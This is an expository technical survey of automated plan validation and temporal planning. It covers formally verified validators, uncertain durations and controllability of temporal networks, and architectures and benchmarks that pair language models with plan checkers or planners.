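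Abdulaziz and Lammich built their own validator with Isabelle/HOL, a program for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. They defined a valid plan mathematically, wrote an efficient program to check plans, and proved that the program accepts exactly the plans that meet the definition. Anyone can therefore find out what the validator accepts by reading the definition instead of the program. Defining plan validity takes about 50 lines in Isabelle, compared with 224 in VAL. The verified validator was about as fast as VAL, but it handled only classical plans without durations.

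Abdulaziz and Koller (2022), in *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning*, did the same for durative actions. They also simplified Fox and Long's definition and proved that the checker can test the invariants at any point between two happenings and get the same result. Their validator calculates with exact fractions, so it doesn't need ε. If `carry` has the extra `at start` condition and begins 0.001 minutes after the door opens, the exact definition allows it, but a validator with ε set to 0.01 rejects it.

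Abdulaziz and Koller compared the two validators on plans for problems from the 2014 competition, and they always gave the same verdict. The verified validator was slower but never took more than a second. It doesn't support changing numbers or continuous effects, so users who need these still have to rely on a program like VAL.

Both verified validators read the PDDL files with an unverified parser, and no proof can show that a definition matches what a modeller intended.

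### Proving that there is no plan

If a planner reports that a problem has no solution, there is no plan to check. Proving that no plan exists may require ruling out an enormous number of schedules. *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (Wang and Abdulaziz, 2025) describes a way to check a planner's claim that a problem is unsolvable.

They translate the planning problem into a network of timed automata, which are state diagrams with clocks. Each durative action becomes an automaton with a clock for its start and another for its end. A counter for each fact records how many running actions need it as an invariant, and no action can delete the fact while its counter is above zero. In the door example, `carry` raises the counter for `open` to 1, so `hold-door` can't end until `carry` has finished.

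A fast, unverified model checker then searches the network. If it finds no way to reach the goal, it outputs a certificate, which a verified program checks. Wang and Abdulaziz proved that if the planning problem has a valid plan, the network can reach the goal. A correct certificate that the goal is unreachable therefore shows that the problem has no valid plan.

The translation tests numeric invariants only at the start and end of an action, so the network may allow some invalid schedules. This can prevent the system from recognising an unsolvable problem, but it can't make a solvable problem look unsolvable, which is the only error the proof needs to rule out.

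Wang and Abdulaziz tested the system on 397 unsolvable problems, allowing 30 minutes for each, and it certified 75 as unsolvable. They also tested unverified programs, including the model checker nuXmv, which recognised 146 of the problems as unsolvable, and the planner OPTIC, which recognised 106.

Some of the problems are easy for a person. In MatchCellar, someone mends fuses in a dark cellar by the light of a match. If a match burns for 5 seconds and each fuse takes 2 seconds, one match is enough for at most two fuses. None of the programs solved more than 3 of the 9 MatchCellar problems, because none could use the fact that the fuses are interchangeable.

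The result still depends on some unverified software, including the PDDL parser and the program that grounds the actions. The method also handles only whole-number quantities and doesn't allow two copies of the same ground action to run at once. Under that restriction, temporal planning without numbers is PSPACE-complete, like classical planning, but it becomes undecidable if copies can overlap and conflicting actions can be arbitrarily close together.

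AI wrote more than 99% of the 15,800 lines that extend the system and its proof to numbers. Isabelle checks these lines just as it does human-written ones, so readers don't need to trust the AI's reasoning, though they do need to check that the definitions and the final theorem state the right thing.

### Translating durative actions into PDDL+

Researchers had long known that processes and events could represent durative actions. *Compiling Temporal Numeric Planning into Discrete PDDL+* (Micheli, Scala and Valentini, 2026) gives the first complete, practical translation to be published, for durative actions without continuous effects.

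The start of each durative action becomes an ordinary action, and a process measures how long the durative action has been running. If the duration is fixed, an event ends the action when that time has passed. If the duration is flexible, the planner ends it with another action.

The fact `ok` starts out true, and the goal requires it to be true at the end. If an invariant fails while its action is running, an event makes `ok` permanently false. In the door example, this happens at minute 8 if `carry` began at minute 4. The translation also adds locks, which prevent conflicting changes at the same moment and reset when time advances.

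Time in the translated problem advances in equal steps of length δ. Micheli and colleagues prove two theorems:

- **Soundness:** every valid plan for the translated problem gives a valid plan for the original one.
- **Completeness:** if the original problem has a valid plan, so does the translated problem for some value of δ.

Both theorems assume that copies of the same action don't overlap. The translated problem is at most polynomially larger than the original, and its plans are at most twice as long.

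The completeness theorem doesn't provide a way to choose δ before a plan is known. With steps of 5 minutes, the clock for `hold-door` would go from 5 to 10, so the event that is triggered at exactly 8 would never happen. If a planner finds no plan for one value of δ, a smaller value may still work.

### What current planners support

Micheli and colleagues compared the translation with planners that handle durative actions directly. They used 80 problems from four domains that combine time with overlapping actions, and most also involve changing numbers. Each planner had 30 minutes per problem. One domain, with 20 problems, has effects that occur partway through an action. Four of the planners don't support such effects, so the table counts only the other 60 problems for them.

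| Planner | Effects partway through an action | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| ENHSP, using the translation | yes | 67 of 80 |
| ARIES | yes | 59 of 80 |
| TAMER | yes | 42 of 80 |
| OPTIC | no | 36 of 60 |
| TFLAP | no | 22 of 60 |
| Patty | no | 19 of 60 |
| NextFLAP | no | 9 of 60 |

ENHSP is a PDDL+ planner, so it supports processes and events directly. The table shows its better configuration. No planner was best in every domain. ARIES and TFLAP solved all 20 MatchCellar problems, and ENHSP solved 12. In a sailing domain with rescue deadlines, ENHSP solved all 20 problems and ARIES solved 6. *Efficient Temporal Piecewise-Linear Numeric Planning with Lazy Consistency Checking* describes a planner that handles continuous effects that change numbers at a constant rate between happenings.

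The choice of planner can also determine the modelling language. Siddiqui, Islam and Noor (2026), in *A Temporal Planning Approach for Intelligent Flood Response*, wrote their model in PDDL2.1 for the planner Temporal Fast Downward and again in the language ANML for the planner FAPE. One of their schedules has 25 actions over 275 time units and begins with two teams boarding a bus while a truck is loaded.

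ANML lets modellers place conditions and effects partway through an action, but PDDL2.1 does not. Suppose the box is in the doorway only during the second minute of `carry`. If `carry` starts at minute 4, the box is through by minute 6, well before the door closes, yet the plan is invalid under the PDDL2.1 model. The modeller could split `carry` into three shorter actions and require an open door only for the middle one. *The Case for Durative Actions* (2011), a commentary on PDDL2.1, objects that planners then have to do extra work to connect the pieces. Fox and Long left out intermediate times because they make the language more complex without letting it express anything new.

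## What changes when durations are uncertain?

In the door example, `carry` always took 5 minutes. Suppose it can now take anywhere from 5 to 9 minutes, while the door still closes at minute 8. No start time guarantees success, because even a `carry` that starts as soon as the door opens may need a ninth minute. If all durations in the range are equally likely, a start at minute s, for s between 0 and 3, succeeds with probability

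(8 − s − 5) / 4 = (3 − s) / 4

Starting just after minute 0 therefore succeeds with probability 0.75, and starting at minute 2 succeeds with probability 0.25.

PDDL2.1 can't describe this situation, because it lets the planner choose any duration in the range. The planner would choose 5 minutes, and a validator would accept the plan. PPDDL has probabilities, but no durations or overlapping actions.

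### What the state has to record

Combining the two languages takes more than adding a random duration to a durative action. In PPDDL, each action ends before the agent chooses the next one, so the agent can predict what happens next from the currently true facts alone. Those facts are no longer enough to make that prediction when actions overlap.

Suppose it is minute 6, the door is open and the box is still on its way. If `carry` started at minute 0, its duration must be between 6 and 9 minutes, and it will finish by minute 8 with probability 2/3. If it started at minute 1, it has been running for 5 minutes, so its duration can still be anything from 5 to 9 minutes, and it will finish by minute 8 with probability 1/2. The facts are identical in both cases, so to satisfy the Markov assumption, the state must also record which actions are running and for how long.

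### Delayed actions and events

In his 2003 proposal, Younes gave actions a random delay. In his notation, `carry` could look like this:

```
(:delayed-action carry
  :parameters (?b - box ?d - door)
  :delay      (uniform 5 9)
  :condition  (and (outside ?b) (open ?d))
  :effect     (and (not (outside ?b)) (inside ?b)))
```

The condition must hold for the whole delay, and the effect occurs at the end. A delayed event has the same form, but the agent doesn't choose it. For example, the door closing could be an event with a delay of exactly 8 minutes.

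To simulate such a model, a program draws a delay for each action and event whose condition holds and starts the countdowns. The action or event with the shortest countdown happens first. The program then cancels the countdown for any other whose condition no longer holds and lets the rest continue. If the program draws 8.5 minutes for `carry`, the door closes first and the box stays outside.

If every delay is memoryless, the elapsed time doesn't matter and the model is a continuous-time MDP. Memoryless means that the remaining delay has the same distribution however long the action has been running, as is true of exponential delays. For example, if an action has an exponential delay with a rate of 3 per minute and an event has one with a rate of 2 per minute, the first of the two occurs at a rate of 5 per minute, and the action comes first with probability 3/5.

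The time left in a uniform delay depends on how long it has already run, so the delay is not memoryless. As Younes points out, a uniform delay of 0 to 6 minutes that hasn't ended after 3 minutes has between 0 and 3 minutes left. A model with such delays is a semi-Markov decision process if only one runs at a time, and a generalised semi-Markov decision process if several overlap. A modeller can approximate the generalised process with an ordinary Markov decision process by splitting each action into a series of memoryless stages, but every stage adds states.

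Continuous time also avoids ties, because two random delays of the kinds above have zero probability of ending at the same moment. In discrete time, an action may add a fact in the same step that an event deletes it. Younes's rule gives both orders equal probability, so the fact ends up true half the time.

Younes proposed expressing goals with deadlines in CSL, a continuous-time relative of PCTL. A formula such as `P>=0.7 [ F<=8 "inside" ]` requires the box to be inside within 8 minutes with probability at least 0.7. Starting `carry` immediately satisfies the formula, but starting it at minute 1 doesn't, because the probability falls to 0.5. When Younes wrote, simulation was the only way to check such formulas for models in which delays can overlap and follow any distribution.

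### Planning while actions are running

*Planning with Durative Actions in Stochastic Domains* (Mausam and Weld, 2008) converts problems with overlapping actions into larger MDPs. Each state contains the ordinary facts and a list of running actions, with the time since each one started. Times are whole numbers. At minute 6, the list would contain (`carry`, 6) in the first case above and (`carry`, 5) in the second.

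The extra information can make the MDP enormous. If ten actions can all overlap and each takes up to 5 time steps, the number of states may grow by a factor of 5¹⁰, or almost 10 million. Uncertain durations also increase the number of states that can follow a decision. If an agent starts *n* actions, each with *m* possible durations and *r* possible outcomes, the number of possible next states is

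(m − 1)[(r + 1)ⁿ − rⁿ − 1] + rⁿ

With four actions, five durations and two outcomes, this comes to 272. If all four actions had the same fixed duration, it would be 16.

Planners can run faster if they let the agent start actions only when something might change, such as when a running action might end. But Mausam and Weld prove that this restriction can make a solvable PDDL2.1 problem look unsolvable. In their example, action *a* takes 4 minutes and needs fact P while it runs and fact Q when it ends. Action *b* takes 2 minutes, makes Q true when it starts and makes P false when it ends. If *a* starts at minute 0, *b* must start between minutes 2 and 4, but nothing changes in that interval, so the agent can't start *b* then.

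Mausam and Weld's planners therefore handle uncertain durations using a simpler type of action. Its effects are available only after it ends, and no other action may interfere with its preconditions while it runs. This rules out `hold-door`, which is useful only because of what is true while it runs.

Even with these simpler actions, an agent may need to make a decision when nothing has happened. A Mars rover might usually transmit its data quickly but take much longer in a dust storm. If the transmission hasn't finished by the usual time, a storm is likely, and it may be better to start another activity. If the duration is uniformly distributed, the expected remaining time only decreases while the action runs. For such durations, Mausam and Weld conjecture that the agent has to make decisions only when something changes.

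The fastest planner in Mausam and Weld's *Probabilistic Temporal Planning with Uncertain Durations* replaces each duration with its average and replans when an action ends early or late. For an action that takes between 1 and 15 minutes, it first assumes 8. If the action is still running after 8 minutes, it assumes 12, then 14 and finally 15. This planner was orders of magnitude faster than one that guarantees the best policy, with little loss in quality. In the worst example Mausam and Weld could construct, its plans took up to 50% longer on average than the best ones.

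Averages can be misleading when actions overlap. If two actions each take 1, 2 or 3 minutes with equal probability, each takes 2 minutes on average, but the average time until both finish is 2.44 minutes. Averages also don't show the risk of missing a deadline. Starting `carry` at minute 1 just meets the deadline if it takes its average of 7 minutes, but it misses the deadline half the time. Mausam and Weld's planners minimise the expected time to reach the goal, which isn't the same as maximising the probability of reaching it by a deadline.

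### Links set by the agent and links set by nature

When the actions are already chosen and a checker only has to determine whether the agent can always meet the time limits, it can use a simple temporal network with uncertainty (STNU), which doesn't need probabilities. As Bhargava and Williams (2019) explain in *Complexity Bounds for the Controllability of Temporal Networks*, the agent chooses some time points and "nature" chooses the others. A contingent link gives the range of durations from which nature can choose. The other links are requirements that the agent has to meet.

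In the door example, the duration of `carry` becomes a contingent link, drawn here as a double arrow, and the other three links stay the same:

```
C_start ==[5, 9]==> C_end      nature sets the duration of carry
```

With an ordinary link in its place, the network would pass the test for negative loops, because a duration of 5 minutes fits. But an STNU has to work for every duration in the range. This requirement has three versions, which differ in what the agent knows when it makes its choices. In the table, *n* is the number of time points and *m* is the number of links.

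| Property | What the agent knows | Requirement | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong controllability | only the ranges | one fixed schedule works for all durations | O(mn) |
| Dynamic controllability | which actions have ended so far, and when | the agent can choose times as it goes and always meet the limits | O(n³) |
| Weak controllability | all durations in advance | every combination of durations has a schedule that works | coNP-complete |

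Strong controllability implies dynamic controllability, which implies weak controllability. The door example has none of these properties, because no schedule works if `carry` takes 9 minutes, even if the agent knows the duration in advance. If the door stayed open for 10 minutes, the network would be strongly controllable, because starting `carry` in the first minute would always work.

*Recent algorithmic advances in simple temporal networks with uncertainty* (Hunsberger and Posenato, 2025) gives an example that requires the agent to react. A technician drives to a client's house, which takes 20 to 40 minutes, and must start a repair within 10 minutes of arriving. The repair takes 30 to 90 minutes and has to fit between 10:00 and 12:00. The technician must also finish within 135 minutes of leaving the warehouse. No fixed start time for the repair works, because the arrival time can vary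 by 20 minutes and the technician can wait for only 10, so the network is not strongly controllable. It is dynamically controllable, because a technician who leaves at 9:40 and starts the repair on arrival will finish by 11:50 at the latest.

A network can be weakly controllable without being dynamically controllable if the agent has to act before an action ends without knowing when it will end. Suppose the door stays open long enough, but someone must start a van's engine 1 to 2 minutes before `carry` ends. They can do this if they know in advance how long `carry` will take. Otherwise, they must start the engine by minute 4 of `carry` in case it ends at minute 5, which is too early if it takes 9 minutes.

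### How a checker decides

To check strong controllability, a program takes each requirement in turn and sets the uncertain durations to their least favourable values for it. The remaining limits apply only to times the agent chooses, so the usual search for a negative loop is enough. In the door example, the total is 8 − 9 = −1, so the plan is one minute short.

Weak controllability is harder to check. Each combination of durations is easy to test, but there may be exponentially many combinations, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm that covers them all.

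Morris, Muscettola and Vidal (2001) showed that a program can check dynamic controllability efficiently, even though a complete strategy can need exponential space to store every possible reaction. The program combines the network's links to derive further limits, including waits, and looks for a type of negative loop. A wait might require the agent to hold off until either an action ends or a certain time passes. *Proactive and Reactive Constraint Programming for Stochastic Project Scheduling with Maximal Time-Lags* (2024) describes how a separate program can use the network and its waits to choose start times during execution, so the agent never needs the complete strategy.

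The fastest algorithm that Hunsberger and Posenato report takes O(mn + k²n + kn log n) time, where *k* is the number of uncertain durations. Most checkers only report that a network isn't dynamically controllable. Hunsberger and Posenato's new algorithm also finds a negative loop that causes the failure, so the user can see which limit to relax or which duration to make more predictable.

More flexible networks are harder to check. "Either/or" constraints let one network cover both periods when two people hold the door at different times, but checking such a network is NP-complete even when the agent controls every duration. Bhargava and Williams also studied networks that combine uncertain durations, "either/or" constraints and conditions that the agent learns about during execution. They proved that checking any of the three kinds of controllability takes only polynomial memory, although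 it may take a very long time.

### From guarantees to probabilities

Controllability can require a lot of spare time. *Algorithms for dynamic scheduling in manufacturing, towards digital factories* (2025) proves that, for factory jobs made up of a series of tasks, a guaranteed deadline has to allow for every task taking its maximum time. If a job has ten tasks that each take 5 to 9 minutes, the guaranteed deadline can't be earlier than 90 minutes. But if the durations are independent and uniformly distributed, the job takes 70 minutes on average and exceeds 80 only about once in 400 runs. A factory might accept that risk in return for a deadline 10 minutes earlier.

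A probabilistic simple temporal network gives each uncertain duration a probability distribution. The user can set a chance constraint, which limits the probability of breaking a requirement. In the door example, `carry` must start within 12 seconds of the door opening to meet a 30% limit, and no start time meets a 20% limit. Holding the door open for 8.8 minutes would reduce the lowest possible probability of failure to 5%, and holding it for 9 minutes would reduce it to zero.

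The exact probability of success can be hard to calculate when a plan has many uncertain durations, because the agent's later choices depend on how long earlier actions took. One approximation limits each distribution to a range and checks the resulting STNU. If the STNU is dynamically controllable, the agent can succeed whenever all durations fall within their ranges. For `carry`, a range of 5 to 8 minutes passes the check and covers 75% of the probability, so the agent can succeed with probability at least 0.75. With two independent durations and ranges that cover 97% of each, the bound would be 0.97², or about 0.94. The method also works when a duration follows a bell curve, which has no maximum and so allows no guaranteed deadline.

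Users also need to know what a chance constraint applies to. Motion planners typically apply one at each time step, according to *Stochastic Robustness Interval for Motion Planning with Signal Temporal Logic* (2022). A limit of 1% at each of 20 steps allows a total failure probability of up to 20%. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) instead assigns each part of a plan to exactly one chance constraint, so different parts can have different limits. All the limits must be below 50%, since users would rarely accept a higher risk.

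### What current planners and languages can express

*Online Planning in MDPs with Stochastic Durative Actions* (Berman, Brafman and Karpas, 2025) combines random outcomes with the full PDDL2.1 style of overlapping actions. Each action has a fixed duration, and the agent tries to maximise the probability of reaching the goal by a deadline.

A deadline can change which action is best. Suppose a risky action takes 1 minute and works with probability 0.8, but failure is a dead end. A safe action takes 2 minutes and works with probability 0.5, and the agent can try again if it fails. With 2 minutes left, the risky action is better. With 3 minutes left, the agent should try the safe action first and use the risky one only if it fails. This plan succeeds with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9.

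Berman and colleagues' planner splits each durative action into a start and an end, then uses Monte Carlo tree search. Each branch has its own simple temporal network, and the planner stops exploring a branch if its network has no schedule that meets the deadline. One version of the planner always starts the chosen action as early as possible, while the other combines information from many branches to choose a start time.

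Berman and colleagues compared both versions with Mausam and Weld's method, which they adapted to plan during execution. In one problem, an agent has to cook and clean before guests arrive, and cooking may make the floor dirty again. With one second per decision, the version that chooses start times succeeded in all 100 runs, while the version that always starts early and both adaptations of the older method never succeeded. On a probabilistic version of MatchCellar, which the older method can't handle, the new planner's success rate ranged from 95% on the smallest problem to 46% on the largest. The new planner isn't guaranteed to find the best policy, even with unlimited time.

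| Language or method | Overlapping actions | Random outcomes | Uncertain durations |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPDDL | no | yes | no |
| PDDL2.1 | yes | no | no, the planner chooses from a range |
| Younes's 2003 proposal | yes | yes | any distribution |
| Mausam and Weld | only if they don't interfere | yes | distributions over whole numbers |
| STNU | yes | no | ranges without probabilities |
| Berman and colleagues | yes | yes | no |

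Berman and colleagues' probabilistic temporal planner reads models written with Unified Planning, a Python library for describing planning problems and passing them to planners. The planner doesn't use uncertain durations.

Applied systems often use fixed durations and replan when necessary. In Siddiqui and colleagues' flood-response model, the same journey takes a bus 18 time units and a truck 25. Both the ANML and PDDL2.1 versions treat travel times as known. If conditions change during execution, the system updates the state and makes a new schedule.

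*BiPOP* (2026) gives every action of a two-armed robot a duration of one unit. Its planner, Temporal Fast Downward, sometimes produces invalid schedules, which VAL rejects before the robot moves. VAL can confirm that the two arms' actions fit together in the model, but because the durations are all the same, it can't show how many seconds the plan will take or whether a slow movement would cause a conflict.

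## How is a language model connected to a plan checker?

VAL can report that a plan is invalid, but it doesn't write a better one. A system that combines a validator with a language model therefore needs a rule for what happens after a rejection. One option is to send the error back to the language model and ask it to try again.

### Propose, check, try again

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, call this design LLM-Modulo ("LLM" stands for large language model). It works as follows:

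1. The language model reads the problem and writes a whole plan.
2. A set of checking programs, called critics, examines the plan. For a PDDL problem, one of them can be VAL.
3. If every critic that tests correctness accepts the plan, the system outputs it and stops.
4. Otherwise, a controller combines the critics' objections into a new prompt, and the language model writes another plan.
5. The loop ends without a plan if it reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

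Other critics can judge style or a user's preferences, and these critics may be language models. People help write the PDDL model that the critics use, but they stay out of the loop. Kambhampati and colleagues leave them out to save their time and to avoid the "Clever Hans" effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's reactions. Someone who keeps prompting a language model until the plan looks right may be supplying the solution themselves.

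### One round of feedback

An example in Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *LLM+P*, shows the kind of mistake that a validator can catch. Five blocks stand in a tower, which from top to bottom is b5, b3, b4, b2, b1. The goal is to have b4 on b1, b1 on b2, and b3 on b5. GPT-4 proposed these moves:

```
1. b5 to the table
2. b3 onto b5
3. b4 to the table
4. b2 onto b5
5. b1 onto b2
6. b4 onto b1
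```

A block can go onto another only if nothing is on top of the second one. The fourth move breaks this rule because b3 is already on b5. A validator could report:

```
Step 4 failed:       (stack b2 b5)
Unmet precondition:  (clear b5)
Relevant fact:       (on b3 b5)
```

The next prompt would contain the original problem, the rejected plan and this report. The language model would have to change only one destination. If b2 goes to the table instead, the last two moves work and the plan reaches the goal.

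A critic can give less information than this, such as "no, try again", or more, such as a list of every error or a suggested repair. *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) reproduces an exchange in which the critics list every error. A user wanted a three-day trip from Washington to Myrtle Beach for at most $1,400, and GPT-4o-mini wrote an itinerary with flights, restaurants and a room. The critics found that the booking broke the room's minimum-stay rule and that the breakfast on day 3 was invalid or missing from the supplied data. The next prompt contained the original request, the data, the itinerary, a list of both errors and an instruction to correct them.

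Listing every error is easier for an itinerary than for a PDDL plan, because the critics can check the room and the breakfast separately. Once an action in a PDDL plan is inapplicable, the domain model doesn't define a state in which to test the next action.

### What an accepted plan guarantees

LLM-Modulo is sound but not complete. For a formal model M, these terms mean:

- **Soundness:** if the system outputs a plan, the plan is valid in M.
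- **Completeness:** if M has a valid plan, the system eventually outputs one.

Soundness depends only on the critics being correct, not on how the language model produced the plan or how often it was wrong before. But critics can only check the plans they receive, so the loop isn't guaranteed to find a valid one. The system's designer has to decide what happens when the rounds run out, such as calling a planner or telling the user that the system has failed.

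Validity in M also says nothing about anything that M leaves out, such as punctures in a deterministic model of the tyre example.

Extra rounds can help less than the single-attempt success rate suggests. In a single attempt, GPT-4 solved 34% of the Blocksworld problems that Kambhampati and colleagues describe. If every attempt at every problem had that chance of success, 15 attempts would solve over 99% of them. With feedback from VAL, it solved 82% within 15 rounds. In Mystery Blocksworld, the same puzzle with misleading names, GPT-4 solved 4% in one attempt. The same calculation gives nearly half after 15 attempts, but it solved only about 10% with feedback. GPT-4 evidently had little chance of solving some problems in any round.

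### How much the loop helped

Gundawar and colleagues tested LLM-Modulo on four kinds of scheduling problem, with a limit of ten rounds. The table shows the percentage of problems solved by two language models from 2024.

| Task | GPT-4o, one attempt | GPT-4o, ten rounds | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one attempt | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel itineraries | 8.3 | 23.9 | 4.4 | 25.0 |
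| Trips through several cities | 3.4 | 40.0 | 39.4 | 47.0 |
| Meeting friends around a city | 49.1 | 59.8 | 57.1 | 69.5 |
| Finding a time in shared calendars | 56.1 | 83.3 | 72.9 | 88.8 |

The loop improved every score, but it still found no acceptable itinerary for at least three quarters of the travel requests.

Part of the improvement came from having more attempts. On the calendar problems, GPT-4o-mini did worse when the critic's feedback was only that a time didn't work than when it included a reason. Feedback that named the first fault was about as good as feedback that listed them all. But when the prompt included several earlier wrong answers, adding the critics' comments on them made little difference. Asking for several candidate answers in each round had a much larger effect, raising the success rate after ten rounds from 61.6% to 87.4%.

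### Leaving the search to a planner

In LLM+P, a person writes the domain file once. For each new problem, the language model receives a description in ordinary English, along with one example description and its PDDL problem file, and writes the new problem file. A classical planner then finds a plan, and the language model translates it back into English.

The planner returns a plan that is valid for the files it receives. Unlike LLM-Modulo, this design can also be complete for those files, because many planners will find a plan if one exists and they have enough time and memory.

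The problem file is the weak point. Without an example to imitate, GPT-4 wrote `(empty)` instead of `(arm-empty)` for the tower of blocks and forgot to put b1 on the table. PDDL treats missing facts as false, so in this file the robot's arm isn't free and can't pick up anything. A user would notice this mistake because the planner would reject the file or find no plan. But if the language model wrote the wrong goal, the planner could return a valid plan for a task the user didn't ask for.

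Liu and colleagues tested 20 problems in each of seven domains. With an example in the prompt, GPT-4 alone found correct plans for 30% of the Blocksworld problems and none of the Barman problems, in which a robot mixes cocktails. LLM+P solved 90% of the Blocksworld problems and all of the Barman problems. It solved none in Floortile, where robots paint patterns on a floor, and without an example file in the prompt it solved none in any domain.

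Kambhampati and colleagues object that this design uses the language model only as a translator and restricts users to problems that the planner's language can express. LLM-Modulo can combine VAL with a budget calculator, a simulator or any other test. They accept that when a planner can solve the problem, it uses far less computation.

### Blocking one action at a time

*SAGE*, the household system with about 250 lines of hand-written rules, doesn't need a full PDDL model. Its rules track where the robot is, what it has found, what it is holding, and which things are open or switched on. To pick something up, for example, the robot must have found an object and have an empty hand. If an action breaks a rule, the gate blocks it and returns a specific reason, such as "no find before pick".

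The language model first divides the task into two to five sub-goals. After a failure, it rewrites only the remaining steps of the current sub-goal and keeps the plans for later ones. In tests with one deliberate failure per task, all the methods recovered every time. This method averaged 1.18 calls to the language model, compared with 2.87 to 3.71 for methods that replanned everything still to be done.

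Across four language models and 38 tasks, the gate blocked 206 actions before they reached the simulator. It raised the share of steps that the simulator accepted by 10.7 percentage points for a simple planner with no checks of its own. This is good evidence that the rules catch real errors, because the simulator accepts or rejects actions independently of them. Three planners that already worked more systematically had gains of 2 to 8 points, which weren't statistically significant. The check took about 0.008 milliseconds per plan.

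On a separate household benchmark, the gate removed redundant steps and helped small language models produce executable plans, but the share of plans that achieved the goal didn't change. All these tests used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and no physical robot carried out the plans.

### Why simulating every step helped so little

In *Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation*, Göbel, Lorang and colleagues (2026) tested whether feedback after every action is more useful than one error message after a whole plan. They used PyPDDLEngine, a PDDL simulator that a language model can operate. The model can request the current state, list the applicable actions, take one, see the result, and start again if it seems to be stuck.

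Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, had three minutes to solve each of 102 Blocksworld problems. For comparison, the same model wrote whole plans without the simulator. A validator tested each plan, and if the plan was invalid, the model started again with no information about the error. Fast Downward, a classical planner, had the same time limit.

| Method | Problems solved | Tokens per solved problem |
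|---|---|---|
| Whole plans, with retries | 65 (63.7%) | 44,705 |
| Step-by-step simulation | 68 (66.7%) | 254,796 |
| Fast Downward | 87 (85.3%) | – |

Simulation used 5.7 times as many tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes) per solution and solved only three more problems. Göbel and colleagues ran each method once per problem, so the three-problem difference could easily be due to chance.

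They attribute the result to the simulator's feedback, which confirms that an action was possible and shows the new state, but doesn't show whether the action brought the goal any closer. A failed test points a programmer to a fault, but a legal move in Blocksworld may make no progress towards the goal, and the language model has to judge this itself. On six problems, it wrongly or prematurely gave up. Retrying whole plans solved four of those six.

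Göbel and colleagues suggest adding an estimate of the distance to the goal. Planners already use one called h_add, which estimates how many actions each part of the goal needs, as if actions never made a fact false, and adds up the results. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, its rank correlation with the length of the shortest plan averaged 0.93 across three domains, on problems that need at most 12 steps. PyPDDLEngine could report h_add after each action, though Göbel and colleagues haven't yet tested whether this would help.

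### Using validator feedback in training

A validator can also improve a language model before anyone asks it for a plan. Verma, La and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Plan*, describe a training method called PDDL-Instruct, which has two phases:

1. The language model studies correct and deliberately faulty plans, with explanations of why each action works or fails.
2. It writes its own plans, including the state after every action. VAL checks each step, and training uses the results to improve first the individual steps and then the complete plans. This repeats for up to 10 or 15 rounds.

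Verma and colleagues compared two kinds of feedback in the second phase. Binary feedback indicates only whether an action is valid, while detailed feedback identifies the failed precondition or the wrong effect. The table shows the percentage of valid plans on 100 test problems per domain, with a limit of 15 rounds.

| Language model | Domain | Before training | Binary feedback | Detailed feedback |
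|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Blocksworld | 28 | 89 | 94 |
| Llama-3-8B | Mystery Blocksworld | 1 | 49 | 64 |
| Llama-3-8B | Logistics | 11 | 72 | 79 |
| GPT-4 | Blocksworld | 35 | 84 | 91 |
| GPT-4 | Mystery Blocksworld | 3 | 44 | 59 |
| GPT-4 | Logistics | 6 | 69 | 78 |

With 100 problems, a gap of five points could be due to chance, but detailed feedback was better in all 12 comparisons, including those with a limit of 10 rounds. Its advantage was largest in Mystery Blocksworld.

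During the test, VAL only marked the plans and gave no feedback. Training makes valid plans more common but doesn't guarantee them. Six of Llama's 100 Blocksworld plans were still invalid, and a user would need a validator to find out which. Verma and colleagues suggest using the trained model inside LLM-Modulo, where it should need fewer rounds. Their method so far covers only basic PDDL, without conditional effects or durative actions.

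### Can language models plan without help?

Kambhampati and colleagues proposed LLM-Modulo because they believed that language models could neither plan nor check plans by themselves. They argued that a language model can't be reasoning its way to an answer, because it takes the same amount of time to produce each token however hard the problem is. In their view, it retrieves something similar to plans it has seen before. Their main evidence was that language models did much worse when the names in a problem were changed, a change that makes no difference to a planner. In their 2024 results, the best language model solved 59% of ordinary Blocksworld problems, but none solved more than 5% in Mystery Blocksworld, which has the same problems with different names.

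Newer language models can write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, so they can spend more computation on harder problems. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested several of them on 360 new problems from eight domains. Some Blocksworld problems had hundreds of blocks, while those in the older PlanBench test had at most five. Each language model had one attempt at each problem and no tools, and VAL checked the resulting plan. The planners used for comparison had 30 minutes per problem. A second version of the problems replaced all the names with random strings.

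| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |

The planners DecStar and Scorpion Maidu each won a track of the 2023 planning competition. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more problems than either when the problems used ordinary names, and nearly as many as Scorpion Maidu when they used random names. Language models can now plan, and newer models have come out since these tests.

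Recognising familiar puzzles behind the random names can't explain most of Gemini's success. In its written reasoning, Gemini identified four of the eight domains, including Blocksworld and Sokoban, from their structure. But with random names, it solved seven fewer problems in those four domains (97 instead of 104) and also seven fewer in the four it never identified (134 instead of 141).

Weaker language models still depend heavily on names. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Qwen 2.5-72B, an older open model, solved 67.5% of 40 Blocksworld problems with the usual names and 40% of the same problems when the names were meaningless.

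The results also vary between domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of 45 problems about making sandwiches for children with allergies, and no planner solved more than 31. Gemini solved only 16 problems about coordinating planetary rovers, while LAMA solved 34. The planners often finished within seconds on one processor core, while the language models needed large clusters of graphics processors.

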